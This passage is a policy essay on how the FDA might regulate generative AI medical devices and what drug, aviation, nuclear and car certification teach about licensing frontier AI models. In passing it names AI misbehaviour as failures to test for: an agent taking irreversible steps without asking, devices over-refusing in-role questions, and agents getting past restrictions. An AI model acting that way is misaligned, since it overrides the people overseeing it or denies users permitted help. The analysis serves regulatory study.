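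The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Officials may not count it as a generative device because, by Innolitics' account, the model handles the conversation while fixed rules determine the medical steps.

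The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy would rank low and telling a diabetic how to adjust insulin would rank high, even though both are only advice. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if software did both alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't lower its rank.

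A function's position on the grid would influence how much evidence its maker needs. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes or how much evidence each region would require.

### An exam and a trial period

Conventional software accepts a limited range of inputs, so testers can cover a representative sample. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI. The FDA's alternative borrows from medical training, where schools test students on a range of skills and then watch them work, because no exam can cover every patient they will meet.

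The exam part, called benchmarking, has ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What testers would examine | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Spotting emergencies, staying within the device's role, admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, information gathering, calculation, communication | Setting a dose without allowing for kidney disease |
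| Generalisability | Consistency, and performance across groups of patients | Changing the advice when a patient rewords the question |
| Agentic conduct (agents only) | Planning, use of tools, checks with people | Taking an irreversible step without asking anyone |

A device can also fail for being too cautious, such as by refusing questions within its role or sending everyone to the emergency department. Testers would examine the finished product, with its filters and instructions, rather than the underlying model alone.

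The FDA would require graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Independence between companies may not be enough for AI graders, given the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found.

The second part is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and risk to patients:

1. Run the device on records of past patients.
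2. Run it alongside normal care, with its output hidden from the staff.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last step.

The FDA hasn't decided what score is good enough. It suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the agency also asks about comparing it with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A device that performs worse than clinicians could still be an improvement for those patients.

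Either comparison needs a large test. Suppose the median doctor misses 4% of emergencies, and a device misses 12 of 300 emergencies in a test, which is also 4%. The 95% interval for the device's true miss rate runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, so it could be missing about 70% more emergencies than the doctor. Even if the device does match the median doctor, its blind spots affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

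Lenz, an expert on device regulation, observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should write requirements for a product with such varied outputs. A pass mark has to be derived from those requirements.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

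The most contentious idea the FDA is considering is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker monitors the device more closely after sale (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The maker could repeat the exam on a schedule and after every update, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or track signs of declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study covers only one version of a product and can bankrupt a company before its first sale, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy makes its money by getting such products through review, but it is right that a study covers only one version, and the early recalls that Lee and colleagues found suggest that existing premarket studies miss a lot.

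Monitoring can be slow to detect harm. Suppose a device gives harmful advice in 1 of every 2,000 conversations and handles 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review a random 200 each month and recognise every harmful answer, they will find one about every ten months on average. By then the device will have given around 500. Sampling the riskiest conversations first would help, if the maker knows which ones they are. Relying on monitoring looks reasonable for a device that advises on skin cream, but for one that decides whether chest pain is an emergency, it would in effect mean testing the device on patients.

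Monitoring also has to have consequences, and Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for this. Congress has already told the agency to report on whether it needs more authority to oversee AI devices in use. Lenz adds that existing FDA guidance allows a similar trade for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

### A confidential file for foundation models

A company that builds a medical device on someone else's model may not know how that model was trained or when it will change. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send a file directly to the agency. The file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents.

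The FDA already uses such files for other components. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

Having a file wouldn't mean the model was approved for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. The weakness is that large AI companies have little incentive to submit a file, since they earn little from medical devices and have secrets to protect. The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Device makers could create some demand for files by choosing only models that have one.

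### The comments filed by October

More than 500 comments came in with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This argument has some force, since a doctor can check one answer but not the system that produced it. But a hospital decides how its staff use the device, and the maker can't control that from a distance.

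The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, supported the two-axis grid but wanted changes to how it works. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because two makers could place similar devices differently on the grid. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk. It rejects the idea of general "competency" and says testers should measure whether a device does specific tasks safely and report where it doesn't.

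The Chamber is probably right on that last point. A medical licence relies on the assumption that someone who passes the exam also has ordinary judgment, and nobody has shown that a language model with the same score does. But testing by task brings back the problem the FDA was trying to solve, because a chatbot that talks freely with patients doesn't have a short list of tasks to test.

Healthcare Dive reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA request, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring requirements and preferred existing quality rules.

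### A petition to skip repeat reviews

Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads X-rays and brain scans, had already petitioned the FDA for a more radical change in October 2025. It asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review if the maker had at least one earlier clearance for a related type. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the maker would instead follow a plan for monitoring, transparency and training after sale.

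The case for the petition is that reviewing one finding at a time doesn't suit software that looks for many at once. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray product can identify 124 findings abroad, but the FDA has authorised it for only five. The company expects a shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and argues that rural patients wait longest for someone to read their scans.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Its main reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that one clearance is weak evidence about a company's next product. Software that marks suspicious spots needs different tests from software that scores how likely a spot is to be cancer. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that one product succeeded should give the next a one-in-three chance of failing.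 Reviewers know more than that, so the true figure may be much lower, but a single clearance is still little reason to skip review.

The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a faulty device. When software flags a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell a real cancer from a false alarm without a biopsy. Makers would have written their own monitoring plans, but the petition included no way for the FDA to evaluate those plans.

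RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements. The American College of Radiology suggested accrediting the clinics that use AI, which would add a check where failures appear.

Carey reports that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, but Innolitics (2026) analysed 20 of them and counted six in favour, six against and eight that gave conditional support. The discrepancy could be due to which comments were selected or how conditional support was counted.

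Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) application for one kind of radiology software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the applications came from companies with earlier clearances. The FDA cites this to show that experienced makers still submit weak evidence, while *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's reply to the refusal, cites it as a sign that the agency asks for the wrong evidence. The statistic alone can't settle the disagreement. It would help to know how many holds led a company to fix a real fault, and how many led only to more paperwork or a product with fewer features. Harrison.ai proposes that the FDA track these feature cuts, which would give the agency its first real measure of false fails.

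The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans instead. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't reduce the evidence needed for a product with many findings. It would prefer the FDA to accept tests of the software alone, in place of costly studies in which many radiologists read the same scans, and to give more weight to data from abroad. That would keep the requirement for review before sale and change only the evidence, which seems a better starting point than an exemption.

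### How frontier models differ from devices

Some features of device review depend on what a device is. Others exist only because a legislature created them.

| | Medical device | Frontier model | Could policy remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The maker states it | Almost anything | No, except for specific products |
| Comparator | An older device or a clinician | None agreed | Mostly |
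| Measurable endpoint | Errors on known cases | Indirect signs of rare, severe harm | No |
| Stable product | Changes need review or an agreed plan | The developer decides | Mostly |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory | Patchy | Mostly |
| Legal power | The FDA can refuse most new devices above the lowest risk | No regular US procedure | Yes |

**Intended use.** Device review depends on what the maker says its product is for, which already causes trouble with chatbots. Speakers at an FDA committee meeting cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health, but general chatbots are outside the agency's authority. Review based on intended use would be useless against the worst dangers of frontier models, because no developer intends its model for cyberattacks. A gate for these dangers has to start from possible harms, as OpenAI's does.

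AI developers sometimes make an argument much like substantial equivalence. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic replied that its older Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerability. The history of the 510(k) route is a reason for caution, because if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the latest can still be much more dangerous than the first. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model to the same baseline, such as what a novice can do with web search and no AI.

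Stroke software has a measurable endpoint because a tester can show it 300 scans with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. Nobody can run a trial in which people try to build a weapon with an AI system's help. Some users of AI systems also look for ways to make them fail, which patients in a stroke trial don't do. Better substitute tasks can reduce these differences but not eliminate them.

A law could make an AI system a more stable product by requiring developers to keep approved versions available to companies that build on them, announce updates and follow agreed change plans. But it couldn't stop users from finding new ways to get more out of an unchanged model.

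Device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. California and the EU require reports of some serious AI incidents, and a US national reporting requirement would be simple to write. Detecting these incidents would still be harder than in medicine, because a doctor usually knows which device was used, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attacker used.

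Congress gave the FDA its main powers over medical devices in 1976, after an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. It let most existing devices stay on sale, and makers then justified new devices by comparing them with those existing ones. A licensing law for frontier models would also have to deal with the models already in use. If developers could justify a new model by comparing it with one that nobody had reviewed, the law would repeat a flaw in device regulation that researchers later traced through 95 artificial hip parts.

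## How drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants are approved

Governments check several kinds of products before use, including medical devices. The certification gates for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants are older than those for medical devices, and each deals differently with dangers that nobody can fully test for. American carmakers, by contrast, need no approval before selling a new model.

### Drug trials on growing numbers of people

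Before testing a new drug on people, a company gives the FDA its laboratory and animal results. The trial can start 30 days later unless the agency blocks it. Testing usually has three phases, according to the review *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*. The table lists these phases with pass rates for 2014 to 2023 from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an article by the pharmaceutical data company Norstella.

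| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Usually 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Which doses are safe? | 47% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | 28% |
| Phase III | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Is it better than a placebo or the existing treatment? | 55% |
| Application for approval | Nobody new | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 92% |

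Multiplying these rates shows that about 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Some of the others may have worked, since companies also drop drugs that would struggle to compete.

A regulator can approve 92% of applications without being lenient, because developers abandon most weak candidates before applying. The same could be true of a certification gate for AI, but outsiders can't tell without a public record of abandoned models, like the registers of drug trials.

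Testing a drug on a few people first limits the damage because a drug mainly harms those who take it, and they have agreed to the risk. A frontier model can harm people who have never used it, and one malicious user among the first hundred might be enough to cause such harm. A small first release therefore protects better against accidents than against attacks.

### Outcomes chosen in advance

An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, such as survival after two years. FDA staff and the company agree on endpoints for each drug, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), and the company normally registers the main one publicly before it has results. Suppose a company could instead pick the best of 20 unrelated outcomes after seeing the results. If each had a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of at least one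 apparent success.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials, mostly on heart disease, that one US health institute had funded. The rules on trial registration changed in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Treatments and trial methods also changed over these years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

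Requiring more trials also lowers the chance of approving an ineffective drug. If such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, it has a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one main trial would generally be enough for approval. BioPharma Dive noted that many drugs had already reached the market this way since Congress changed the law in 1997.

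Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) explains that Makary and Prasad announced the one-trial default in a medical journal, without formal guidance or rulemaking, and that both have since left. In July, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, the FDA said that some policies Makary had announced in journals were not official, so the status of the one-trial default is unclear. Even a mature gate's criteria can become uncertain if officials change them informally.

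### Approval first, confirmation later

Some patients would die before a Phase III trial finished, so since 1992 the FDA has given some drugs for serious conditions accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. Drugs reach patients about three years earlier this way, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

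Fortune (2024) reported on a study of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval, but only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to Advisory Board (2024). So at least nine had received regular approval without showing a clinical benefit. Ten had left the market and seven were still in trials. The time that a drug without a benefit stayed on the market did fall, from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

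Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how much early access benefited patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. About 179,000 patients received drugs approved in this way between 2012 and 2020. They gained roughly 76,000 years of life, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. But three approvals produced 68% of the gain, and fewer than half of the patients took a drug that has been shown to extend life. For 17% of patients, the approval under which they received their drug was later withdrawn.

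The early approvals did a lot of good, but mostly through a few drugs that nobody could identify with certainty at the start. Confirmatory trials are therefore essential, but many are late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines. Lateness can also be a warning about the drug. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials that showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval.

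According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, the FDA sometimes grants regular approval on a surrogate endpoint from the start. This removes the requirement to confirm the drug's benefit, even though the benefit is still uncertain.

Most AI safety tests are also surrogates. For example, a score on a set of hacking exercises stands in for what attackers could do to real targets. A developer that releases a model on such evidence rarely has to confirm the evidence by a fixed date or lose permission to sell the model.

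### The cost of strictness and of leniency

Both kinds of error can kill many people. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Delay also kills people, though nobody can identify them. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Part of the delay had come from a shortage of reviewers, which a regulator can fix without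 lowering its standard.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, examined the standard itself. Let *q* be the probability that a drug works, α the chance of approving it if it doesn't, and β the chance of rejecting it if it does. If the two errors cost *C*₁ and *C*₂, the expected cost of a decision is roughly:

(1 − *q*)α*C*₁ + *q*β*C*₂

For a trial of a given size, lowering α (the chance of approving an ineffective drug) raises β (the chance of rejecting an effective one). The best α depends on the disease, but the FDA's usual limit is 2.5% for all diseases. Isakov and colleagues estimated the harm from each error using data on how much death and disability each disease causes, and included the harm to patients during the trial. The best α was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. For prostate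 cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lenient. In an earlier version of the analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

A commentary from FEE, a free-market think tank, argues that the calculation understates the harm of caution, because expensive trials also discourage companies from developing drugs at all. But a looser limit would make approval weaker evidence that a drug works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and trials are large enough to detect 80% of those at the 2.5% limit. The FDA would approve 80 drugs that work and about 23 that don't. With the same trials and a limit of 27.8%, it would approve about 99 that work and 250 that don't. A dying patient with no alternative might accept those odds, but the next company would find it harder to show that its drug was better than the existing ones.

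The same method would usually favour being strict about catastrophic misuse when applied to frontier models. A cancer patient bears most of the risk of a useless drug but also stands to gain from a good one, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may get little benefit from the model that made it possible.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators classify each possible failure by its worst effect and then decide how rare that failure has to be. The same classification determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop the software involved.

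| Category | Typical effect | Target chance per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | D |
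| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

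Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't demonstrate such a low rate. For hardware, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent pumps each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is one in 10 billion. No single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities works only if nothing can disable both pumps at once. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The designers had thought this so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

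Aircraft software fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design, and nobody can look up a failure rate for such mistakes as they could for a pump that wears out. Regulators therefore certify how the manufacturer developed the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard, Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that their tests exercise the program's logic. For example, if reverse thrust needs the wheels on the ground and the throttle at idle, the tests have to show that it is blocked when either condition alone is unmet.

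DO-178C states that meeting one of its software levels doesn't imply any particular failure rate. The claim that careful development limits failures to one in a billion hours is a professional judgment. Decades of safe flying now support it, but that evidence didn't exist at the start. The judgment also depends on the software having good requirements. The 737 MAX's MCAS software largely did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous.

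### Machine learning in aircraft

If a manufacturer trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, an engineer can write the requirement "detect the runway" but can't trace it to particular weights among millions. Tests of program logic also become uninformative, because the code mostly repeats the same arithmetic and processing one image can run nearly all of it. Testers can instead measure how many of the network's artificial neurons their test images activate, but Zheng and colleagues conclude that this gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

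The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", set out in a 2024 concept paper. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather, lighting and runway type. It then shows that its data represent those conditions, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and checks that small changes in the image don't cause large changes in the output. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people and that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

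The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing methods and sets no criteria for manufacturers to meet. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and calls for starting with low-risk uses to gain experience.

Both regulators can start with limited uses of AI because a runway detector does only one task and a pilot can take over. EASA's method begins with a description of the conditions of use, which would be hard to write for a chatbot.

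### Permission to build and permission to operate

A US nuclear plant traditionally needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and then, once the plant is nearly finished, an operating licence. *Certified Safe* proposes similar gates before training and before deployment.

Requiring separate permissions to build and operate a nuclear plant lets a regulator stop a bad design early, but a late refusal is very expensive. The Shoreham plant in New York cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because local and state officials opposed its evacuation plan. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence instead. Under this process, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission settles most questions before construction and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass.

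An AI developer would probably welcome the same certainty before an expensive training run. But a newly trained model may have abilities that nobody expected, whereas a reactor built to an approved design behaves much as engineers predict. A combined licence for a model would therefore need to give the regulator more room to refuse approval after training.

### How engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

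Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident. They start with an event that could lead to one, such as a nuclear plant losing its outside electricity while it still needs power to cool the reactor. They then draw a tree of what might happen next, with a branch wherever a safety system could work or fail.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.05 a year |
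| Both backup generators fail (0.02 each) | 0.0004 |
| Nobody restores power before the batteries run out | 0.1 |
| All three happen and the core is damaged | 0.000002 a year |

This path leads to core damage about once in 500,000 years. Engineers get the number for each branch from operating records, or from a separate diagram of how smaller faults combine. They add up the frequencies of all the paths that lead to core damage and compare the total with a benchmark, which in the United States is one case per 10,000 reactor-years. They then estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people it would harm.

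If a flood also disables both generators in 1% of power losses, the frequency rises to about once in 19,000 years, 26 times higher, because the generators no longer fail independently. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

An event tree also omits any path that the analysts didn't think of, and it handles human decisions poorly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a stuck valve misled the operators into cutting back the emergency cooling. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and five had melted down, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. That average includes both good and bad designs, such as Chernobyl's, so it doesn't disprove any one plant's estimate, but it is a reason to be suspicious of very low risk estimates.

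Sabotage is usually left out too, because nobody can estimate how often per year someone will decide to attack, and an attacker will look for the plant's weakest point. The NRC handles sabotage separately. It specifies the kind of attack a plant must be able to repel and stages mock attacks at least every three years. AI misuse is more like sabotage than equipment failure, so a safety case built on multiplied probabilities would suit accidents better than attacks.

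### Cars that need no approval

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers to test them, investigates defects and can order recalls. Like carmakers, OpenAI certifies its own products, but the government writes the carmakers' standards, and many are exact. For instance, the roof of an ordinary car must withstand three times the car's weight.

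Road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966, when Congress created this system, to 1.09 in 2013. Seat belt laws, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving account for much of the decline, but it shows that a product can become far safer without approval before sale.

The system works less well where no standard exists. NHTSA learned about problems with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, from accidents on public roads. It began investigating in 2021 after a series of crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was good enough, because updated cars had also crashed.

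### AI Now's study of the FDA

The most detailed comparison between drug approval and AI is by the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies. The comparison draws on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, so its conclusions are expert judgments rather than experimental results. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

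AI Now found that the FDA's approach best fits AI products with a definite use, because a reviewer can ask whether the product works and is safe. It doubted that the approach would work for the general-purpose models underlying these products, whose uses nobody can list, and suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide for those. Gates that start from a few named dangers, such as OpenAI's, largely avoid this problem.

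According to the study, drug companies cooperate because they can't sell a drug without approval, while a large AI company can treat a fine as a business expense. AI Now found that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. The quick suspension of Fable 5 suggests that an AI product can be easier to recall than a drug.

Drug reviewers weigh benefits as well as harms, and AI Now thinks AI policy has neglected the benefits. Without evidence that a product works, no one can judge whether its risks are worth taking. AI Now also warns that the fees that fund the faster reviews give companies influence over the agency, which has to account to them for its budget.

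### What the older industries have

| | How reviewers anticipate failure | Record of past failures | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trials with a comparison group | Reports of side effects | Stated diseases and doses |
| Aircraft | Physics, and failure rates of parts | Accident investigations | Approved flying conditions and trained crews |
| Nuclear plants | Reactor physics, and failure rates of parts | Thousands of reactor-years | One site and one purpose |
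| Cars | Crash physics | Police and insurance records | Mostly public roads |
| Frontier models | Tests, with no agreed theory of how training produces behaviour | A few years of patchy reports | Almost any task |

Of the three, drugs are the closest match to AI systems. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they can legally prescribe an approved drug for diseases it wasn't approved to treat. Regulators can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works because they can count how many patients recover. Developers of frontier models also lack a full theory of how their models work, but they have no ethical way to count the worst outcomes.

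### Gates that began with poor knowledge

None of these industries understood its product well when certification began. AI Now points out that drugs were once as opaque as AI is today, and credits the FDA with making companies do the research that changed this. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The FDA then reviewed drugs it had approved for safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This approach was much tougher on older products than the one Congress later took with medical devices.

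The US government had licensed dozens of reactors before the first full risk assessment of a nuclear plant appeared in 1975. Aircraft had needed certificates since the 1920s, but two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954 before regulators understood how repeated changes in cabin pressure weaken a fuselage. Investigators found the cause by putting a Comet in a water tank and raising and lowering the cabin pressure until the metal tore.

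This history is a good reason not to wait for better science before introducing AI gates, because it shows that a gate can get that science funded. But each industry learned partly from deaths, and could keep learning that way because no single failure was large enough to stop the process. Those running a gate against AI catastrophes would have to learn mainly from smaller failures and near misses.

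Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that they report promptly. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) suggests this system and the FDA's database of harmful incidents as templates for AI incident reporting, but warns that vague reporting rules could produce too many reports to be useful. An AI version would need to define a near miss, for example as a case in which an agent gets past a restriction without causing harm.
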